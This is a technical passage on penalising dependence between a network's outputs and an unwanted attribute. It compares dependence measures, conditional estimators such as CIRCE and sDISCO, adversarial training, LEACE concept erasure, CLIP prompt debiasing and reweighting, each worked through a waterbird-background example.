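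The penalty can apply to the output or to the network's internal representation. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) penalise the part of the representation that the final step uses. If that part is independent of the attribute, so is everything computed from it. Kavak and colleagues penalise only the output, which is less restrictive because the representation can still encode the attribute. For example, a network may need to register the lighting in a photograph to correct for it.

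### Covariance and mutual information

The simplest measure is the covariance,

cov(f(X), A) = E[(f(X) − E f(X)) (A − E A)].

On a batch, averages replace the expectations, and squaring the covariance penalises positive and negative associations equally. With water coded as 1 and land as 0, the bird classifier's predicted classes have a covariance of 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 with the background, and the background classifier's have a covariance of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

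Zero covariance implies independence for two yes-or-no variables but not in general. The earlier counterexample, called the *split classifier* below, outputs 0.5 for every land image, 0.1 for half of the water images and 0.9 for the other half.

Mutual information has no such blind spot. For predicted classes it is

I(Ŷ; A) = Σ p(ŷ, a) log₂ [p(ŷ, a) / (p(ŷ) p(a))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of class and attribute. For the bird classifier this is 0.9 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.05/0.25), the 0.53 bits given earlier. The background classifier's 1 bit is the most that a two-valued attribute with equal shares allows.

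Dependence is hard to estimate during training because counts of predicted classes change in jumps and so provide no gradient. One remedy treats f(X) as the probability of predicting "waterbird" and replaces the counts with average probabilities. But this version uses only the average output on each background, so it gives the bird and background classifiers 0.53 bits each and the split classifier zero. Detecting dependence in the probabilities themselves requires estimating their whole distribution, which takes more data.

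### Kernel measures

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions through a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/2σ²), which is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how fast it falls. If s and s′ are outputs for two random water images, and t and t′ for two random land images, then

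MMD² = E k(s, s′) + E k(t, t′) − 2 E k(s, t).

The batch estimate averages k over the corresponding pairs. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which for a two-valued attribute means independence. With the kernel k(s, t) = st, MMD reduces to the difference between the two averages, so it does not detect the split classifier's dependence.

MMD needs groups to compare, so it doesn't directly suit an attribute such as age. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses a second kernel for the attribute and asks whether examples with similar outputs also have similar attributes. From a batch of n examples, Shkabrii and colleagues estimate it as

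HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)².

K contains the similarity of every pair of outputs, L contains the similarity of every pair of attributes, and H subtracts row and column averages. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries of the product.

For *characteristic* kernels, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent. With linear kernels, HSIC between two scalar variables is their squared covariance. A method reported as using HSIC may therefore penalise only linear dependence.

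### Distance correlation and maximal correlation

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced distance correlation in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008). It replaces the similarities in HSIC with ordinary distances, so it needs no kernel width. To estimate it, compute |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| for every pair in the batch, subtract the row and column averages, and add back the overall average. Do the same for the attribute. The average product of the two centred tables is the squared distance covariance, dCov², and

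dCor² = dCov²(f(X), A) / √(dVar²(f(X)) dVar²(A)),

where dVar² is the distance covariance of a variable with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1. If the variables have finite averages, it is zero only when they are independent. For the split classifier it is 0.45.

Maximal correlation is the highest Pearson correlation that any transformations u and v can produce:

max over u, v of Corr(u(f(X)), v(A)).

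Maximal correlation is also zero exactly when the variables are independent, as *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains. It is 1 for the split classifier, because u(s) = |s − 0.5| separates water from land perfectly.

When both variables are discrete, the maximal correlation is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries p(ŷ, a)/√(p(ŷ) p(a)), so no search is necessary. For the bird classifier, this matrix has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. Its singular values are 1 and 0.8, so the maximal correlation is 0.8.

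For continuous variables, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, propose training extra networks to find u and v while the main model is trained to reduce the resulting correlation. They also propose an alternative that reduces an upper bound on the maximal correlation, again estimated by a network. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) likewise treats training as a min-max problem, and gives an algorithm with a convergence guarantee for binary attributes. Without such a guarantee, the measured correlation may be low only because the search for u and v failed.

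### The measures on the 1,000 images

The table uses predicted classes. The kernels are Gaussian with σ = 1, and the values conditional on the label are averages over waterbirds and landbirds.

| Measure | Bird | Background | Bird, given label | Background, given label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.53 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| MMD² | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
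| HSIC | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every marginal measure heavily penalises the perfect classifier, while no conditional measure penalises it. The choice between a marginal and a conditional penalty therefore matters more here than the choice of measure.

The measures differ in how they treat rare counterexamples. Conditioning on the label lowers HSIC for the background classifier from 0.039 to 0.005, because most birds of one kind share the same background. If only 1% of waterbirds were on land and 1% of landbirds on water, the conditional HSIC would fall to about 0.00006, so the same λ would have almost no effect. The squared distance correlation would remain 1, although its estimate would depend on very few images.

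The mixed classifier gives waterbirds a probability of 0.95 on water and 0.60 on land. This gap of 0.35 is less than half the background classifier's gap of 0.8.

| Measure of f(X), given label | Mixed | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| MMD², σ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Squared distance correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Maximal correlation | 1 | 1 |

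The last three measures have the same value for both classifiers. Among birds of one kind, each classifier's output takes exactly two values, so the output fully determines the background. Even a gap of 0.001 between those values would give the same result. A real network's outputs also vary for other reasons, so a tiny effect of the background would produce a low distance correlation. But a confident network whose outputs hardly vary within a class could incur a large penalty for a difference of no practical importance.

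### Conditioning on the label

If the label is discrete, the simplest way to measure conditional dependence is to split the batch by label, compute the marginal measure in each part and average the results. The tables use this method for the values given the label.

Splitting each batch by class leaves fewer images for each estimate. The Waterbirds training set has so few images of waterbirds on land that about 47% of random batches of 64 contain none. In those batches, every waterbird is on water, so the penalty can't detect any reliance on the background within that class. When a batch contains just one waterbird on land, the estimate depends on the peculiarities of that image.

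Data can't be split by a continuous label, such as the angle of a face, because hardly any two examples share a value. Two common solutions are to give more weight to examples with similar labels and to use regression to subtract what the label predicts.

The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC), which Park and Muandet proposed in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020), uses regression. For each value of the label, it compares the joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent given that value. HSCIC is therefore a function of the label, and it is zero for almost every label value exactly when the two variables are conditionally independent given the label.

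A kernel estimate of the dependence between a network's output and an attribute, given the label, takes three regressions on the label. One predicts the kernel features of the output, one those of the attribute, and one those of the two together. The first and third must be refitted on every batch because the output changes after each training step, and a batch has few examples to fit them on.

### Moving the regression out of training

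Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid the repeated regressions with a measure called CIRCE, for "conditional independence regression covariance". It relies on a theorem by Daudin from 1980, by which f(X) ⟂ A | Y holds exactly when

E[ g(f(X)) · (h(A, Y) − E[h(A, Y) | Y]) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The expectation given the label appears only in the second factor, which doesn't involve the network. An engineer can therefore estimate it once, before training starts.

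The bird data show why centring one side is enough. Among waterbirds, the label predicts a background value of 0.9. Subtracting this leaves a residual of 0.1 for the 90% on water and −0.9 for the 10% on land. For the mixed classifier, the average product of output and residual is

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.0315.

This is its covariance with the background among waterbirds. The same calculation gives 0 for the bird classifier and 0.072 for the background classifier.

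The function h must also take the label as an input. If a classifier scored waterbirds higher on water than on land, and landbirds lower by the same amount, the covariances for the two kinds of bird would cancel in an average over all images. A function that is zero for landbirds would still reveal the dependence among waterbirds.

CIRCE covers many such functions at once by using kernels. On a batch of size B, the estimate is

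CIRCE = tr(K (L ∘ R)) / (B(B − 1)),

where K and L contain the similarities of outputs and of labels, ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and R contains the products of the attribute residuals for every pair. With sufficiently rich kernels, the true value is zero exactly when conditional independence holds.

CIRCE gets its residuals from a regression on M separate examples. In a favourable case, its error shrinks like 1/√B + 1/M^(1/4), where B is the batch size. Halving the regression's contribution then takes 16 times as many examples, which is practical only because the regression is done once. The outputs still come from the batch, so CIRCE doesn't remove the problem of rare groups.

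Another approach, based on the generalised covariance measure (GCM), is to regress the output and the attribute on the label and penalise the covariance of the residuals. It needs no kernel features of the attribute, but Pogodin and colleagues constructed a case that it misses. Their network had to predict a shape's vertical position and ignore its horizontal position, which equalled the label plus a multiple of ξ², where ξ was symmetric random noise. The recorded attribute was ξ. Because E[ξ³] = 0, ξ has no covariance with ξ², so the GCM doesn't penalise a network that relies on the horizontal position. CIRCE can detect this reliance because it also uses non-linear features of the attribute.

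*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) applies HSIC, instead of the covariance, to the residuals from kernel regressions. This detects non-linear dependence, but it can also indicate dependence between variables that are independent given the label. Let the output be Y × N₁ and the attribute Y × N₂, where the label Y, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. The output and the attribute are independent given Y, and both have an expected value of zero at every Y, so regression on the label removes nothing. But both are more spread out when |Y| is large, so their squares have a covariance of 2, and HSIC would penalise a network that already satisfies conditional independence. The paper proves its method consistent under an assumed model of the data, and some such assumption is necessary.

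### Conditional distance correlation in one pass

Kavak and colleagues use weights instead of regression. They start with the distance covariance among examples with a given label, averaged over labels. They prove that, for Euclidean distances and finite averages, this quantity is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. Existing estimators of it took too much memory for training neural networks. The *single-shot* estimator, sDISCO, calculates the same sample value.

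1. For each pair of the n examples in the batch, compute the distance between the outputs, D_kl = |f(x_k) − f(x_l)|, and the distance between the attributes, G_kl.
2. Compute weights W_ij = K_h(yᵢ, yⱼ) / Σ_k K_h(yᵢ, y_k), where K_h is a kernel of width h. Row i gives most weight to examples whose labels resemble that of example i, and each row sums to one.
3. Compute the weighted average distances M = WD and N = WG. The entry M_ik is the average distance between the output for example k and the outputs for examples with labels like yᵢ.
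4. For each i, combine three sums:
   - T₁ = Σ_k Σ_l W_ik W_il D_kl G_kl
   - T₂ = (Σ_k W_ik M_ik)(Σ_k W_ik N_ik)
   - T₃ = Σ_k W_ik M_ik N_ik
5. The squared distance covariance around yᵢ is Vᵢ = T₁ + T₂ − 2T₃. Repeat step 4 with D in place of G, and then with G in place of D, to get the two variances.
6. Divide each Vᵢ by the square root of the product of its two variances, and average over i.

The mixed classifier can serve as an example, with a kernel so narrow that only birds of the same kind receive weight. Two random waterbirds have different backgrounds with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and when they do, their outputs differ by 0.35. So T₁ = 0.18 × 0.35 = 0.063. T₂ is the product of the average distances, which are 0.063 for outputs and 0.18 for backgrounds, so T₂ = 0.0113. T₃ is 0.0315, so V = T₁ + T₂ − 2T₃ = 0.063 + 0.0113 − 0.063 = 0.0113. The variances are 0.0040 and 0.0324.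 Dividing V by the square root of their product, which is also 0.0113, gives the value of 1 in the table.

The direct method centres the distance tables separately around each of the n labels. Doing this for the whole batch at once creates an array with n³ entries, which takes about 4.3 gigabytes when n = 1,024 and each number takes four bytes. Expanding the product of the centred tables cancels most terms and leaves only the three sums above. Ordinary multiplication of n × n matrices gives these sums for all i, and each matrix takes about 4 megabytes. Memory therefore grows with n² instead of n³, although the arithmetic still grows with n³.

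A simpler variant, DISCO_m, uses the direct method but centres the tables around only m randomly chosen labels. Kavak and colleagues set m to 20% of the batch. They timed the methods on a face dataset, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table gives each method's time in seconds per pass through the training data.

| Method | Batch of 64 | 256 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCE | 20.6 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 28.3 |
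| HSCIC | 21.6 | 21.5 | 25.6 | 29.5 |
| Direct method, all labels | 36.5 | 38.5 | 42.2 | Out of memory |
| DISCO_m | 22.0 | 22.7 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| sDISCO | 21.8 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 29.1 |

Oddly, DISCO_m ran out of memory at a batch size that the direct method could handle, so memory use evidently depends on the code as well as the formula. The new estimator is about as fast as CIRCE and HSCIC, so speed is no reason to prefer it to them.

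The paper's main definition divides the average covariance by the average variances, whereas the estimators calculate a ratio for each label and then average the ratios. Both versions are zero in the same cases but can otherwise differ. Kavak and colleagues found that their first code for sDISCO didn't match the correct formula, so results from that code are for a slightly different penalty.

### Choosing the kernel and λ

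The kernel on the label determines how much the penalty conditions on the label. For the perfect bird classifier, the squared conditional distance correlation should be zero. With landbirds coded as 0, waterbirds as 1 and a Gaussian kernel of width h, it is zero at h = 0.1, but 0.43 at h = 0.5 and 0.63 at h = 1, almost the marginal value of 0.64. Too wide a kernel therefore makes a nominally conditional penalty marginal in practice, so it penalises the perfect classifier. With a continuous label, too narrow a kernel is also a problem, because each example then has almost no neighbours to compare with.

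A narrow kernel on the outputs can make the penalty insensitive to changes in the gap between water and land. With σ = 1, MMD² given the label was 0.12 for the mixed classifier and 0.55 for the background classifier. With σ = 0.1, both values round to 2.00, the maximum. Training could then more than halve this gap with almost no reduction in the penalty, so the penalty initially does little to shrink it.

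Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty that behaves better in this respect. It uses the same three averages as MMD but combines their logarithms:

D_CS = log E k(s, s′) + log E k(t, t′) − 2 log E k(s, t).

With σ = 0.1, this gives 12.25 for the mixed classifier and 64 for the background classifier, so reducing the gap lowers the penalty from the start. Liu and colleagues also plotted how several penalties change with small changes in a model's parameters, and concluded that theirs was the most stable.

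Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that, for normal distributions, D_CS never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, and they describe D_CS as the tighter of the two. But this bound only means that a low KL divergence guarantees a low D_CS. A model trained to a low D_CS could still have a high KL divergence.

The effect of a given weight λ depends on the measure it multiplies. The bird classifier has a loss of 0, and a constant output of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Under a marginal penalty, the constant output becomes the better of the two once λ exceeds 17 for squared covariance, 1.3 for mutual information in bits, or 1.1 for squared distance correlation. A classifier between these two may be better than both at a lower λ. Under a conditional penalty, the bird classifier is optimal for every λ because its loss and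 penalty are both zero.

In practice, researchers try many settings. Kavak and colleagues tried 36 combinations of λ and kernel width for their own estimators, 108 for HSCIC and 125 for CIRCE. For five of their six datasets, they chose among the results using a validation set without the bias, as Reimers and colleagues did. A hospital with only biased data couldn't do this.

### What a penalty near zero can establish

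Once the penalty is close to zero, a permutation test can help check whether conditional independence holds for a discrete label. The test repeatedly shuffles the backgrounds among the waterbirds and, separately, among the landbirds, recomputing the measure each time. If the classifier satisfies conditional independence, the original value should be typical of the shuffled values.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no comparable test exists for continuous labels. A test is valid at the 5% level if it wrongly reports dependence in at most 5% of samples, for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds. They show that a valid test also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the form of the dependence and however large the sample, so it does no better than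 ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

Roughly, the reason is that a continuous label can hide information in its fine detail. If the output and the attribute were both functions of the label's ninth decimal place, for example, they would be independent given the exact label but look strongly dependent among examples with nearly equal labels. No finite sample can rule this out, so a test that must avoid false positives in all such cases can't detect real dependence either.

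The theorem applies to tasks such as predicting a shape's position or a patient's blood pressure, but not to the bird data or to classification in general when the label is the only variable in the condition. Even where the theorem applies, a penalty can still improve a network without a guaranteed error rate. But a penalty near zero is evidence of conditional independence only under further assumptions, usually that the distributions change smoothly with the label.

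Shah and Peters proposed the GCM as a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. Under mild conditions, it is valid if the two regressions on the label are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) likewise identifies regression error as the main difficulty for kernel tests, because whatever the regression fails to remove looks like dependence. Choosing a kernel specifically to detect dependence can make a test much more sensitive, but it can also increase false alarms, even when the regression is fitted on separate data.

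### Is independence more than one needs?

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) object in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* that a general dependence penalty may target the wrong quantity. Suppose a company wants the jobs it recommends to have the same average salary for different groups of people. Full independence would also require the salary distributions to have the same spread and shape, even if some groups care more about flexible hours or remote work. Training could then sacrifice accuracy even when the averages are already equal.

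Their alternative penalises only the variation in the average prediction:

DPVar = Var_A( E[f(X) | A] ).

For a continuous attribute A, the inner average of f(X) given A is unknown and changes as the main model learns. Training therefore uses a second model to predict f(X) from A, which is refitted throughout.

One experiment used simulated data with two useful features. The first feature's average varied with the attribute along a curve designed to have no linear correlation with it. The second feature had a constant average, but its spread varied with the attribute. To equalise average predictions, a model should ignore the first feature and keep the second. One of the two proposed algorithms came close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range, while the other covered a shorter range. Neither a squared-correlation penalty nor HSIC could detect the curved relationship.

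The HSIC penalty in that comparison used linear kernels, so it detected too little dependence to show that requiring full independence is too strict. The evidence against full independence comes from the argument itself and from adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover the attribute from the predictions. Adversarial training also failed to approach the best trade-off, but this may be because it is difficult to tune.

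A general penalty does at least control the gap in averages. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that the largest difference between groups in average output, measured before the conversion to probabilities, is at most a constant times √HSIC with linear kernels. For a single output and a two-valued attribute, the relationship is exact:

gap = |cov(f(X), A)| / (P(A = 0) P(A = 1)).

For the bird classifier, this gives 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, the gap found earlier. The constant in the general bound can be as large as a multiple of 1/p, where p is the smallest group's share, so the guarantee is weak when a group is rare.

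Making the dependence small is therefore enough to make the averages similar, but it is stricter than necessary. Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on how people will use the output. The split classifier has a DPVar of zero because its average output is 0.5 on both backgrounds. But if someone applies a threshold of 0.8, it labels half of the water images "waterbird" and none of the land images.

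## How else can an attribute's influence be removed?

A dependence penalty needs a formula that estimates dependence from a small batch. Adversarial training replaces this formula with a second network. Projection methods instead edit the representation, often after training. Reweighting changes the training data so that the attribute no longer predicts the label.

### Training against an adversary

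In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the classifier's output or internal representation. Meanwhile, the classifier learns to predict the label and to make the adversary's predictions worse. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, write the objective as

min over f, max over g of E[loss(f(X), Y)] − λ E[loss(g(f(X)), A)],

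where g is the adversary. Its loss has a minus sign, so maximising over g makes the adversary as accurate as possible.

With the usual logarithmic loss, the best adversary outputs P(A | f(X)), and its average loss is the conditional entropy H(A | f(X)). This is at most H(A), the loss from always guessing the overall frequencies, and it equals H(A) exactly when f(X) ⟂ A. The difference, H(A) − H(A | f(X)), is the mutual information between A and f(X), so with a perfect adversary the method penalizes mutual information. Sometimes no classifier is both optimal for the label and independent of the attribute, and λ then sets the compromise between the two, as Louppe and colleagues point out.

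On the bird data, guessing the background with no other information gives a loss of 0.69. An adversary given the bird classifier's output can lower this to 0.33, because 90% of waterbirds are on water. This objective therefore penalises the perfect classifier, as any marginal penalty does. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, show that also giving the adversary the true label changes the target to f(X) ⟂ A | Y. The adversary can reach a loss of 0.33 from the label alone, so the bird classifier's output no longer helps it. The output of either the background or the mixed classifier still helps, because it reduces the loss to zero.

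One of their examples shows how a classifier can reach marginal independence. The attribute A is 0 or 1, a hidden quantity equals A plus noise, and the label depends on that quantity. The classifier receives A and a noisy measurement U of the hidden quantity. Ordinary training gives a score of about 0.7U + 0.7A, and adversarial training gives about 0.6U − 0.6A + 0.6. Subtracting A from U leaves only the part of U that A does not affect. Deleting A from the input would not achieve independence, because U also contains information about A. The model has to use A to cancel its influence, as in the earlier insurance example.

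Many implementations train both networks at once with a gradient-reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced to make features similar across data sources. The layer sits between the representation and the adversary, and one training step works as follows:

1. The encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, passes it to both the final classification step and the adversary. The reversal layer leaves it unchanged.
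2. The adversary adjusts its own parameters to lower its loss.
3. The gradient of the adversary's loss travels back towards the encoder, and the reversal layer multiplies it by −λ.
4. The encoder adds the result to the gradient of the label loss and adjusts its parameters.

The reversed gradient decreases any feature whose increase would help the adversary. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) calls the gradient reversal layer a "pseudo-function" because no real function can satisfy both R(h) = h and dR/dh = −I. The label gradient may still push the encoder in a direction that helps the adversary, so Zhang and colleagues subtract the component in that direction from the label gradient.

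### Why a failed adversary proves little

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, as inferred in the dataset from language and location, from an adversary network. Labels and races were balanced, so random guessing would be right half of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, so race seemed to be hidden. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new network, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It identified race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the figure was 64.5%, so the method removed only some of the information.

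Using five adversaries at once reduced the new network's accuracy to 54.8%, but using ten stopped the main network from learning its task at all. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because new networks could also recover race from the training tweets. Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets whose authors' race remained easy to identify contained rarer words, which the networks had seen too few times to adjust properly.

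Another likely reason is that the theory assumes an optimal adversary at every stage. In practice the encoder changes after each step, so the adversary may fail to predict the attribute only because its current rule is out of date. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) replaces the adversary with a network that estimates mutual information, and compares each image's features with the unwanted attributes of similar images. This method also depends on how well a network keeps up with a changing encoder.

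Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking the result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data. Even if that attacker fails, a stronger one might succeed. But a successful attack on the representation doesn't prove that the predictions depend on the attribute, since the final step may ignore the relevant features.

### Projecting out a direction

Suppose that a network represents each image as a vector h and that the background shows up along a direction v of length one. The amount of background in h is then vᵀh, and subtracting it gives

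h′ = h − (vᵀh)v.

Nothing is left along v, because vᵀh′ = vᵀh − vᵀh = 0. For several directions, let them be the columns of a matrix V. The part of h that they account for is Vc, where c minimises ‖h − Vc‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives VᵀVc = Vᵀh, so the projection is

h′ = [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ] h.

The difficulty lies in finding the right direction. Let h have two coordinates, where h₁ is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and h₂ is 1 for water and −1 for land. Projecting out (0, 1) removes the background and leaves the bird intact. But an engineer who doesn't know this direction might estimate it by comparing the average representation on water, (0.8, 1), with the average on land, (−0.8, −1). The estimated direction includes the bird, because most birds on water are waterbirds. Projecting it out leaves only the combination h₁ − 0.8h₂:

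| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Landbirds | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The average is now zero on both backgrounds, and the sign still identifies the bird. But among waterbirds, the value is much higher on land than on water.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that equal averages are exactly what it takes to defeat linear prediction in the following sense. For an attribute with finitely many values, these conditions are equivalent:

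- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- The average representation is the same for every value of the attribute.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.

Equal averages are enough because, for any linear predictor, some constant then does at least as well. With a convex loss, replacing the predictions for each attribute value with their average can't increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction for the average representation of examples with that value. If every attribute value has the same average representation, all examples receive the same prediction after the replacement.

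Many edits satisfy these conditions, and LEACE makes the smallest one, measured by the mean squared change:

h′ = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (h − E h).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of h, and P projects onto the span of Σ^{−1/2}Cov(h, A). The formula rescales the data to give all directions equal variance, finds the component that covaries with the attribute, and subtracts it on the original scale. For the birds, the result is (h₁ − 0.8h₂, 0), with a mean squared change of 1.64, compared with 1.78 for the orthogonal projection above. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a fixed subspace, but the conditions specify only which direction must vanish, so LEACE can use a different subspace with a smaller mean squared change.

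The guarantee holds only for convex losses, although people often summarise it as saying that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. In the bird example, the linear rule "water if h₁ − 0.8h₂ is positive" is right for 900 of the 1,000 images, because the sign reveals the bird and the bird predicts the background. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because a constant prediction minimises its convex loss here. A non-linear classifier could identify every background, because all four values in the table are different.

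The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, and later layers of a network are usually non-linear. *LEACE* therefore proposes erasing the attribute at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that earlier erasers have changed. It conjectures that blocking every non-linear predictor without damaging the representation is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

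### Erasure when the attribute predicts the label

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the large gap among waterbirds in the table is no accident. The covariance between the edited representation and the attribute has two parts:

Cov(h′, A) = E[Cov(h′, A | Y)] + Cov(E[h′ | Y], E[A | Y]).

LEACE makes the left-hand side zero. If the label and attribute each have two values and are associated, and the average of h′ still differs between labels, the last term is not zero, so the covariance within labels has to cancel it. In the bird example, with the background coded as 1 and −1, the last term is 0.288 and the covariance within each kind of bird is −0.288. Under these conditions, linear predictors can always use the representation to predict the attribute to some extent, either overall or given the label. This is the linear version of the conflict between demographic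 parity and equalized odds.

An experiment in *LEACE* fits this result. The researchers erased gender from the embeddings (vector representations) that the language model BERT produces for short biographies, then used the edited embeddings to predict people's professions. The typical gap in true positive rate between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

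He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes the covariance within each label instead. For birds of one kind, only h₂ varies, and the result is (h₁, 0.8h₁). TC-LEACE leaves the bird score unchanged and replaces the background score with the value predicted from the bird score alone. Fitting the eraser requires both the label and the attribute, but engineers can then apply it to new images without either.

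They tested both erasers on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, a network that saw only the embeddings detected tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Tubes were still detectable from the embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis, but an auditor who relied on the first comparison might have missed this. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost, but tubes remained about as detectable within each diagnosis as they were after LEACE. Its guarantee on the fitting data therefore did not fully extend to new patients and non-linear attackers.

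Complete erasure would not solve this problem either. Suppose the label and the attribute are independent coin tosses, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation is then independent of the attribute, but anyone who also knows the label can work out the attribute from it.

A mask is a simpler kind of projection that sets some coordinates to zero. Shkabrii and colleagues learn a mask during training and keep a coordinate if it varies less within classes than within attribute groups. In the bird example, h₁ has a variance of 0 for each kind of bird and 0.36 on each background, so they would keep it. They would drop h₂ because it varies more within each kind of bird than on each background. The mask can't guarantee independence by itself, so they combine it with an HSIC penalty.

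### Directions from text

The CLIP model maps images and text to vectors in the same space. It can classify a picture without further training by choosing the description, such as "a photo of a waterbird", whose vector is closest to the picture's. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) found in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* that the descriptions' vectors were already biased. The vector for "waterbird" had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with a description of a water background and 0.65 with one of a land background. For "landbird", the similarities were 0.66 and 0.75.

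The unwanted direction can therefore come from text, without labelled images. Chuang and colleagues describe the backgrounds in words, use the vectors for these descriptions as the columns of V, and apply the orthogonal projection to the vectors for the class descriptions. If a classifier compares vectors by their inner product, only the text vectors need to change, because projecting the description has the same effect on this product as projecting the image.

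A few phrases may describe an attribute poorly, however. In one version of CLIP, plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy on the CelebA hair-colour task from 72.8% to 71.1%. The researchers therefore adjusted the projection so that pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" would end up close together. If P₀ is the original projection and zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of a pair, the new matrix minimises

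‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the set S of pairs. This has an exact solution, so it needs no training, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 76.1%.

Removing several unwanted attributes at once is harder. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) used UrbanCars, a benchmark in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the class. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. Accuracy fell to 3.2% with PRISM, a method that uses a language model to suggest the attributes and then learns a projection to remove them. When PRISM was given the two true attributes, accuracy was 17.7%, still below the ordinary classifier.

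Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two text directions overlap (their cosine similarity is 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the matrix formula above completely removes both directions if V contains them, even when they overlap. The projections probably also removed information about the cars, a possibility Mertia and colleagues raise too.

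### Reweighting the 1,000 images

Engineers can also change the data. *Joint balancing*, as Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) define it in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, gives each example the weight

P(Y) P(A) / P(Y, A).

In the bird table, each label and each background has a probability of 0.5. A majority image therefore gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and a minority image gets a weight of 0.25/0.05, or 5.

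| Group | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

Label and background are now independent. Balancing only the labels or only the backgrounds would change nothing, because the table already has 500 of each. Keeping 50 random images per group would also make label and background independent, but it discards 800 images. Using each minority image nine times would do the same and bring the total to 1,800.

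With these weights, relying on the background no longer reduces the loss. The background classifier's average loss rises from 0.33 to 1.20, while the loss for a constant output of 0.5 stays at 0.69. Unlike the weights in group DRO, these depend only on the counts and stay fixed during training. Both kinds of weights have little effect on a large network that fits every training image.

### When balancing fails

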